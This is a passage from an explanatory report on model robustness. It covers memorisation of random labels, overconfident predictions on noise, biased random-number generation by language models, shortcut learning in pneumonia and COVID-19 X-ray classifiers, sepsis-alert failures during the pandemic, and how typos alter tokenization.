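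The result also held on ImageNet, a larger dataset with about 1.28 million training pictures and 1,000 labels. A bigger network learned 95.2% of the random labels but got only 0.11% of new pictures right, when chance is 0.1%. The networks could also learn the labels of pictures made of random pixels, and they began to fit these sooner than real photographs with random labels. Two images of static probably differ more from each other than two photographs of frogs do, which makes them easier to tell apart.

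A random label has nothing to do with its picture, so a model can only get it right by memorising it. This takes little room. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts). A random label with ten options takes 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. If image networks store information at a similar rate, the small Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, has room for nearly 6 million bits, and the random labels would fill less than 3% of that.

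The experiment undermines a standard explanation of why a low error on the training examples carries over to new ones. Classical theory guarantees this for models that are too rigid to fit any labels they are given. One measure of rigidity, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best available model can match labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin flip, averaged over many rounds of flipping. If the score is near 0, the models can't follow random labels, and the theory guarantees a small gap between the error on training examples and the error on new ones. There is no such guarantee for models that score near 1, because they can match any labels. Zhang and colleagues' networks score near 1, yet they do well on new pictures when the labels are true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle.

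Networks also learn real patterns. A network that had merely stored its training pictures could not label 86% of new ones correctly. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks memorised the wrong ones and still used the pattern in the rest, so accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. It also found that some standard safeguards against overfitting make it harder for networks to memorise without making it much harder for them to learn real patterns.

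*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that no new theory is needed. It says a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still be biased towards simple solutions, so it learns a pattern if the data has one and otherwise memorises the data. The paper reproduces the effect with simple linear models. Zhang and colleagues had a similar example, in which a much simpler method fitted the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits exactly and got only 1.2% of new digits wrong. I find this account fairly convincing as a description, though it doesn't explain why a given network tends towards particular solutions.

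Unlike a shortcut, memorised labels show up at once in the ordinary test, but the perfect training score gives no warning.

### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for pictures that mean nothing to people but that a network labels with great confidence. Their evolutionary search changed images at random and kept each change that raised the network's confidence in some label. Within 50 rounds, it produced static that a handwritten-digit recognition network labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

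Static worked much less well on AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.6%, though the search reached 99% for 45 of them. A second search, which built images from regular shapes and repeated patterns, reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, about the level of natural photographs. These images often contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". AlexNet had learned features that separate baseballs from the other 999 classes, and those features were enough for it to label an image "baseball" even when the image contained no ball.

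The fooling images are adversarial inputs in this report's terms, because somebody searched for them. The researchers retrained the models with these images added to the training data as a separate class. For ImageNet, this reduced the median confidence that a new search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%, but for handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

Noise that nobody has optimised is a fairer test of ordinary use. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) tested networks on noise images made by shuffling the pixels of real pictures or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave its top label an average confidence of 82.5% on this noise, compared with 94.9% on real test photographs. A network trained on handwritten digits did better, averaging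 46.3% on noise and 99.1% on digits. Both networks had ten labels, so the right output for meaningless noise would have been 10% for each label.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type, become more confident as the input moves further from anything they were trained on. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

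For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies and adds, so each label's score is a linear function of the input. A different pattern gives a different linear function. The network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides.

Now take any input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. As there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a last region and stay there for good. From then on, the score of each label k is

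score of k = α × (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. Unless two labels happen to tie, one has the largest value of vₖ · x, and its lead over every other label grows in proportion to α.

The softmax formula turns these leads into percentages. With two labels, the confidence in the leading one is 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)). Suppose the lead is 0.5 × α. The confidence is then 62% at α = 1, 88% at α = 4 and 99.3% at α = 10. It rises as the input gets stranger, even though the input provides no more evidence for the label.

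Pixel values have a limited range, so a real image can't move outwards for ever, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The researchers therefore tested what happens in practice. For the CIFAR-10 network, multiplying random noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough to produce 99.9% confidence. When they cut the enlarged values back to the permitted range to make valid images again, 99.9% of those images still received more than 95% confidence.

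Softening all the scores by a constant factor, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the problem to a larger α. Not all learned models have this problem, though. Hein and colleagues show that in a radial basis function network, whose units respond to how close an input is to a training example, all the scores shrink with distance, so the labels end up about equally likely. For ordinary networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score is designed to overtake the others far from the data, and proves that confidence in the real classes then can't become arbitrarily high.

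### Detecting unfamiliar input

A detector for out-of-distribution input is meant to flag such cases before anyone relies on the label. The simplest version flags an input when the network's top confidence falls below a threshold. A common way to score it is to set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then count how many unfamiliar pictures also pass.

Hein and colleagues scored their CIFAR-10 network this way before and after retraining it to give every label equal confidence on noise and on the worst images near that noise:

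| Unfamiliar pictures | Let through, ordinary training (%) | Let through, retrained on noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred noise | 81.8 | 0.0 |
| House numbers | 78.3 | 11.8 |
| Classrooms | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 71.5 | 71.1 |

The retraining solved the problem for this kind of noise and helped a lot with house numbers, but it did not help with photographs that looked more like the training data. In practice, mistakes on such photographs are more likely than mistakes on noise, because a working camera rarely produces pure static.

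The results from 2025 and 2026 do not suggest that anyone has found a general solution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes existing methods, and the table above shows why someone might. A classifier's confidence only compares the known classes with each other, so it can be high for inputs that belong to none of them. Hein and colleagues' digit network, for instance, gave letters of the alphabet an average confidence of 82%. New detectors are still being published, including *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

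*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests 10 methods for the related task of predicting a model's accuracy on a whole set of shifted data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some kinds of shift, such as artificial corruptions, but not on all complex real-world shifts. So a detector that does well on noise may still do poorly when the data come from a different hospital or city.

### Asking a language model for a random number

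Given random labels or static, a model may find a pattern where there is none. Asking it for a random number tests whether it can avoid producing a pattern itself. Each number from 1 to 100 should come up 1% of the time. Because this target is known exactly, irreducible uncertainty can't explain a model's failure to meet it.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a language model for random numbers and coin flips, repeating each request 200 times. The model gave 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the researchers ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

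The bias can depend on the language of the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to flip a coin 50 times in each of four languages, with reasoning switched off. GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly answered heads in French. A fair coin gives between 36% and 64% heads in more than 95% of such runs, so some of the milder results, such as 36% for Kimi K2.5 in English, are weak evidence of bias, unlike the extreme ones.

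In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 probability distributions. When every draw was a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed a statistical test on all 15 distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one answer, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%. Models may do better this way because they can see their earlier numbers and compensate for them.

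*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) used 448 problems and a more lenient test on 100 draws. The best model passed 32.6% of the problems and GPT-5.4 passed 15.2%, while an ordinary random-number generator passed them all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8% when tested on only two draws and 4.7% when tested on 100. Its individual answers were plausible, and the fault showed only when many were combined. Letting models reason first raised scores by at most a few points.

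Researchers disagree about where the habit comes from. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, attributes it to human biases in the training text. In pooled surveys described by Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, 28.4% of 1,770 people picked 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9, nearly three times the 10% expected if all digits were equally likely.

Ansari's own measurements suggest that the text is only part of the story. Instead of collecting answers, he calculated the probability that each model gives to every number, which removes sampling error. He then compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns them into assistants. His measure is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely:

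distance = ½ × [ |P(1) − 1/N| + |P(2) − 1/N| + … + |P(N) − 1/N| ]

For random numbers from 1 to 30, a fair generator scores 0 and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.967. The base version of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.135. The tuned version scored 0.966 and put nearly all its probability on 17.

Tuning made the choice less even in all 15 pairs of models Ansari compared. The tuned models also avoided round numbers, while the base models did not. If the training text alone were responsible, the base models should have shown the habit just as strongly. The comparison is imperfect because only the base models saw two worked examples before answering. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and many were small.

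### People and random sequences

People are poor at producing random sequences too. *FLIPS* (2026) cites research that identified individuals from how their "random" numbers departed from chance, and another study in which ChatGPT-3.5 was better than people at producing random sequences. Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold reported in 1997 that the sequences people consider most random switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, whereas a fair coin switches 50% of the time.

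People also look for patterns when they only need to guess. Suppose a light comes on at random, on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%. Someone who always guesses left is correct 70% of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70% of trials, which psychologists call probability matching. Their guesses are correct 58% of the time, because left guesses match the light on 49% of trials (0.7 × 0.7) and right guesses match it on 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

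Matching lowers the score by 12 points here, but it may come from a habit that is useful elsewhere. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler found in 2008 that people who matched were more likely to spot a real pattern when the sequence later contained one. A language model can match for a different reason, which is that chat systems commonly pick answers at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives left a probability of 70%, picking this way loses the same 12 points. To score 70%, it would have to pick the most likely answer every time.

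Even specialists find it hard to tell chance from a weak pattern. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky examined the "hot hand", the belief that basketball players are more likely to score after a run of successful shots. They found no good evidence for it, and the belief became a textbook example of seeing patterns in noise.

In 2018, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the usual analysis was biased. Flip a fair coin three times and note what share of the heads are followed by another head. Six of the eight possible sequences have a head that is followed by something:

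| Sequence | Share of heads followed by heads |
|---|---|
| HHH | 1 |
| HHT | ½ |
| HTH | 0 |
| HTT | 0 |
| THH | 1 |
| THT | 0 |

The average share is 2.5 / 6, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. A player who hits 50% after a run of hits in a short record is therefore doing better than chance. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this and found that players in the original shooting experiment shot more than 10 percentage points better after three hits than after three misses. The size of the effect in real games is still disputed, but it was a mistake to call the belief a plain illusion.

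### Playing at random against a predictor

If nobody can predict a fair coin, acting at random might seem a good way to defeat a machine that predicts. Matching pennies is the simplest game in which to test this. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's average winnings per round are

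(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

At p = ½ the first bracket is zero, so the average is zero whatever the opponent does. No predictor, however powerful, can do better than that against a fair coin. But a player who flips a coin also can't take advantage of a predictable opponent. If the opponent always showed heads, a player who noticed would win a point every round, while the coin player would still average zero. Individual results also vary by luck, and after 100 rounds the coin player may easily be 10 points up or down.

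A predictor can exploit a biased player. If GPT 5.1 played the first role with its English coin flips, which showed heads 84% of the time, an opponent who always showed tails would win an average of 0.68 points per round. With its Chinese flips, GPT 5.1 would lose an average of 0.08 points per round. Human choices can be exploited too. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine that looked for patterns in its opponents' choices, and it won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against people.

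A fair coin is also the right choice only when the stakes are even. Suppose the first player gets 3 points for a match on heads and everything else stays the same. If that player flips a fair coin, the opponent can hold the average to zero by always showing tails. If the player instead shows heads at random with probability one third, the average is a third of a point per round whatever the opponent does. Playing well therefore requires working out the right probabilities as well as choosing at random.

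Abaskohi and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models stated the correct mix for a game of this kind but then made biased choices. The practical remedy is to have the model use an ordinary random-number generator to make the draw, which Zhao and colleagues note is already common practice.

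## Hospital models at a new site and in a pandemic

A chest X-ray often contains several patterns that a model can learn. Pneumonia shows up as cloudy patches in the lungs, but the image also contains signs of which hospital took it, such as the look of the scanner's output or a marker in the corner. A model that relies on those signs can do well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly elsewhere. Even at a single hospital, the patients can change after the model is trained, as they did in the spring of 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

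### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to find pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. The 158,323 X-rays were labelled from radiologists' reports. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

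Sicker patients probably explain part of that gap. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed, because a Mount Sinai scan counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

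| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a modest drop.

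The model trained on both hospitals scored an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of their scans, well above its score on either hospital alone. Many of the pairs compared to calculate the AUC for the mixture consist of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospitals, regardless of how the lungs look. This didn't help in Indiana. At a threshold that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of the scans without pneumonia from the two training hospitals and 77% of those from Indiana.

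### What the name of the hospital is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a model can gain this way. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans. At A, 340 patients are ill, compared with 10 at B, and the rest are healthy. A rule that ignores the lungs gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one.

Of the 350 ill patients, 97.1% come from A, and of the 1,650 healthy patients, 60% come from B. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the ill patient is from A and the healthy one is from B, and it ties when both are from the same hospital:

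AUC = 0.971 × 0.600 + ½ × (0.971 × 0.400 + 0.029 × 0.600) ≈ 0.79

On the real mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai scans, Zech and colleagues found that the same rule scored 0.861. It scored higher than in the invented example mainly because the NIH supplied most of the test scans, so more of the healthy patients came from the hospital with the low score.

Networks can easily identify which hospital a scan came from. One that the researchers trained to do this was right for 99.95% of NIH test scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. An especially strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. That number may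 overstate how widespread the clues are, since a deep network's output for one region also depends on the surrounding parts of the image.

Using a model only where it was trained doesn't remove the problem either. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error in 6,254 portable scans. The researchers later learned that the two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could also use where a scan was taken to help predict pneumonia.

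These findings don't prove that the pneumonia models used the hospital as a clue, so Zech and colleagues tested this with five training sets. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
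| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did at the hospitals it was trained on, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. When those hospitals had equal disease rates, the gap between their results and Indiana's almost disappeared. The differences within the Indiana column are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases, but the drops from the training hospitals to Indiana in the four sets with unequal rates are too large to be due to chance. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut for predicting the disease.

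### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and many combined a new collection of positive scans with an older collection of negative ones. In such a dataset, a scan's source perfectly predicts whether it is positive. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021.

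DeGrave and colleagues built one dataset in the usual way, combining 408 COVID-positive X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second from positive and negative scans from the same region of Spain, which they expected to lower the risk of a model learning differences between sources instead of signs of disease. The first model's AUC fell from 0.995 on new scans from its own sources to 0.70 on the Spanish data. A model trained on the Spanish data fell from 0.992 to 0.76 when tested on the first dataset. The first model lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, and the second lost about 47%.

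The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish scans as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Without that restriction, a difference in how visible the disease was could have explained the drop, because scans in scientific papers probably show unusually clear disease, while many Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but may have had normal-looking lungs.

The researchers then looked for the features behind the predictions. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a network's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained another network to turn negative scans into convincing positive ones and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers.

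The most direct evidence came from editing scans by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the text markers between one positive and one negative scan. The network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The positive patient's probability fell only from 99.99% to about 99%, so the network did not rely on the marker alone. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the scan, where they tended to appear in positive scans, increased the predicted odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold.

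These models probably harmed few patients. In an announcement from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that doctors had likely used them rarely or never in patient care, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one such model had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

### Why training favours the easier cue

When a marker and a cloudy lung both predict the label, a network can reach a low average error by using only the marker. Training tends to favor the simpler cue, which is known as simplicity bias. The network learns the marker first because it looks much the same every time, so every scan that contains it adjusts the network in the same direction. Cloudy patches vary in place, size and density, and ribs partly hide them, so different scans adjust the network in different directions.

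After that, the network learns little about the lungs. The COVID-19 networks used a loss function that makes the adjustment from each example proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start, p is about 0.5. Once the marker has raised p to 0.99, the adjustment is one-fiftieth the size, so the network gets very little further training on any cue it has not yet learned.

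This bias is not always harmful, because a simple rule is often the right one. Dagaev and colleagues argue only that a simple solution to a hard problem deserves suspicion. The bias may do more harm with medical images. Developers often shrink X-rays to 224 pixels on a side to suit networks designed for photographs. Zech and colleagues point out that this can erase fine signs of disease while leaving a bold marker readable.

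DeGrave and colleagues found that two simpler models did no better on outside data. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the network's design had made little difference, while collecting better data had made a sizeable one.

### Remedies and their limits

Training on data from several hospitals may have helped in the pneumonia study, where the model trained on two hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana and the single-hospital models scored 0.725 and 0.756. But that model also produced the misleading 0.931 on data from the hospitals it was trained on. Adding hospitals helps less if their shares of ill patients are very different, because the model can then still use the hospital as a clue to whether a patient is ill. DeGrave and Janizek therefore told Physics World that every institution in a study should supply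 both positive and negative scans.

If the data already exist, a developer can change how much each example counts. In the invented example, the four groups are 340 ill and 660 healthy patients at A, and 10 ill and 990 healthy patients at B. If each group gets the same total weight, the hospital no longer helps predict illness, because ill patients make up half of the weight at each hospital. But the 10 ill patients at B then get a quarter of all the weight, so a network may memorise them. No weighting can help in worst-case confounding, where two of the four groups are empty.

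Reweighting by group requires knowing what the shortcut is. Dagaev and colleagues avoid this requirement by first training a very small network, then giving less weight to examples that it already gets right with confidence. In their test, 30% of the training images carried a telltale mark, such as a short coloured line. The small network's weights separated marked from unmarked images with 91.5% accuracy. Weights from a full-sized network reached 70.0%, no better than calling every image unmarked. The method improved accuracy when the marks became misleading and reduced it slightly when they stayed helpful. The test used small photographs with artificial marks. In medicine, the method might also give less weight to the most obvious cases of real disease.

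Another approach is to remove the cue. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), Janizek, DeGrave and two colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier so that its output would not depend on whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. It did better at outside hospitals than a standard model. Cropping the image to the lungs is a cruder way to remove such cues. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that a network given only the lungs relied on areas radiologists also consider important, but the results still showed a bias towards particular databases.

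Removing cues also fails in worst-case confounding, where a scan's source and the disease always go together. Some methods train a network to discard information about the source, but in this case the network would also have to discard information about the disease.

The remaining option is to check the model at each new hospital. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) suggest running it silently first, so that staff can compare its output with what happens to patients before anyone acts on it. This takes many cases, since even 3,807 scans from Indiana narrowed the AUC of the two-hospital model only to between 0.745 and 0.885.

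A model can also pass a test at a new hospital by relying on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays at new hospitals too, so shortcuts based on either could still work there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube may score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

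### Sepsis alarms in the first COVID-19 wave

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the University of Michigan's committee on clinical AI, explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the model's score runs from 0 to 100 and is meant as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. Michigan set the alarm to go off at 6. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients scoring exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in that time.

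Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems and aligned the weeks to each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and reached 23% over the following two weeks.

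Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients, and the total would not have risen. The additional 410 alerts a day must reflect patients with higher scores than before.

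Nurses at Michigan reported getting more alerts than they could handle. The hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

### Which part of the distribution changed

A higher score can mean that patients are sicker or that the model is wrong about them. To tell these apart, it helps to distinguish covariate shift, concept shift and a third kind, base-rate shift. Let x be the model's input, such as a fever, and y the answer, such as sepsis. Covariate shift changes P(x), the mix of inputs, but not P(y | x), the chance of each answer given the input. Base-rate shift changes P(y), the overall frequency of each answer, but not P(x | y), so ill patients look as they did before, and so do healthy ones. Concept shift changes P(y | x) in a way that a new base rate alone does not explain.

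Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have bacterial sepsis, and that fever affects 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. The figures are invented:

| Situation | Patients with fever | Of these, with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 260 | 80 | 31% |
| Covariate shift: fever twice as common, same risk for each feverish patient | 520 | 160 | 31% |
| Base-rate shift: sepsis half as common | 230 | 40 | 17% |
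| Concept shift: a new virus gives 60% of patients without sepsis a fever | 620 | 80 | 13% |

Under covariate shift alone, a fever-based alarm goes off twice as often but is no less accurate. Base-rate shift makes it less accurate, but the hospital can correct the probabilities if it knows the new rate of sepsis. The odds of sepsis given fever were 80:180, and the overall odds of sepsis fell from 1:9 to 1:19. Multiplying the old odds given fever by 9/19 gives new odds of about 0.21, or a probability of about 17%. Correcting for concept shift requires new data on which feverish patients turn out to have sepsis, and such data barely exist in the first weeks of a new disease.

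Finlayson and colleagues, including Singh, describe the Michigan case as concept shift, writing that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis and made the model raise spurious alarms. The counts from the 24 hospitals can't confirm this, because alerts rise in both the second and fourth rows of the table, and Wong and colleagues, also including Singh, did not measure whether the alerts were right. The hospitals' patients had clearly changed, so covariate shift is close to certain. Concept shift is plausible, since COVID-19 causes fever without bacterial infection, but the main evidence for it is the judgement of the people who ran the system.

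Whether a sepsis alarm for a COVID-19 patient was wrong also depends on what counts as an error. A patient with failing organs may be in as much danger as the score indicates. But hospitals had built their response to the alarm around bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate warning could prompt the wrong treatment.

A high score could mean that a patient was in danger or that the patient was unlike those in the training data, and there was no separate signal to show which. Hospital staff had to respond to the problem themselves, and did so when nurses complained and a committee acted.

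Most shifts are slower and easier to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested an intensive-care sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. On patients from 2017 to 2019, the model missed about one more case and raised about seven more false alarms per 100 admissions. A method that adapted the model using unlabelled recent data did about as well as simply training on data up to 2016.

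### Clinicians and simpler rules

Wong and colleagues did not compare the alarm with doctors' judgement or a simpler rule over the same weeks, so their figures can't show whether either would have coped better. A rule based on temperature and heart rate might well have gone off more often too, because COVID-19 affects both.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores that predict when a hospital patient will deteriorate, using 362,926 patient encounters. A machine-learning model called eCART did best. But NEWS, a points system that staff can calculate without a computer, beat the other two AI scores, one of them also made by Epic. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for Epic's deterioration score.

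Simple rules can also lose accuracy under shift. *Prognostic Accuracy of Early Warning Scores for Clinical Deterioration* found that NEWS2, an updated version of NEWS, was the least accurate of the common scores it tested in COVID-19 patients. The update added a scale that tolerates lower oxygen levels, to avoid giving too much oxygen to patients with a particular breathing problem. One possible explanation for the low accuracy is that this scale is a poor fit for a disease whose main danger is low oxygen.

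The Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly before the pandemic, so COVID-19 can't be the whole explanation for its weakness. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* cites an outside test in which the model had an AUC of 0.63, detected 33% of sepsis cases, and was correct in only 12% of its alerts. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the test used data from Michigan hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and that the model rarely found a case that staff had not already flagged. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average AUC of 0.65 for the model in outside tests, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests at three sites.

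### Newer sepsis models

Epic has since updated the model, and the results are better but still vary from site to site. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), the new version had an AUC of 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth.

A sepsis model with a good AUC can also raise many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.86, but at the chosen threshold the updated model caught 62% of the cases and raised about six false alerts for every true one.

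These accuracy figures don't show which cues the model uses. Sepsis models have an obvious potential shortcut, much like the chest tube. An order for antibiotics and blood cultures shows that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that uses such orders as input can seem to predict sepsis by detecting the doctor's suspicion.

The 2026 results suggest that this explains only part of the newer models' success. When researchers tested whether the updated Epic model could predict sepsis before clinicians recognized it, its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it got right, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites.

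*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) tested this by discarding every prediction made after certain orders. Excluding predictions made after orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUC slightly under one definition of sepsis and did not lower it under two others. Excluding those made after the first order for a lactic acid blood test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUC to 0.75 under one of the definitions. The model could still rank patients fairly well before that order, when a warning is most useful, but less well than its overall score implied.

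## Language models given typos, scrambled words and irrelevant sentences

People can usually understand a question despite a misspelled word, so typos test a language model much as random noise tests an image network. Recent models handle most typos, but typos still lower the accuracy of even strong models by several points when the models answer without much reasoning. Irrelevant sentences are a separate problem because they are readable, and the model has to identify them as irrelevant.

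### How a typo changes the model's input

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and gives the model a number for each one. A common word such as "apple" is often a single token. The misspelling "apepl" is not on the list, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter pieces, perhaps "ap", "e" and "pl". All three pieces appear in the model's training data as parts of other words, but rarely in this order, and none of them has much to do with fruit.

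A small change to the text can make a large change to the model's input. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this for five families of tokenizer in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word altered only 1.0 to 1.7.

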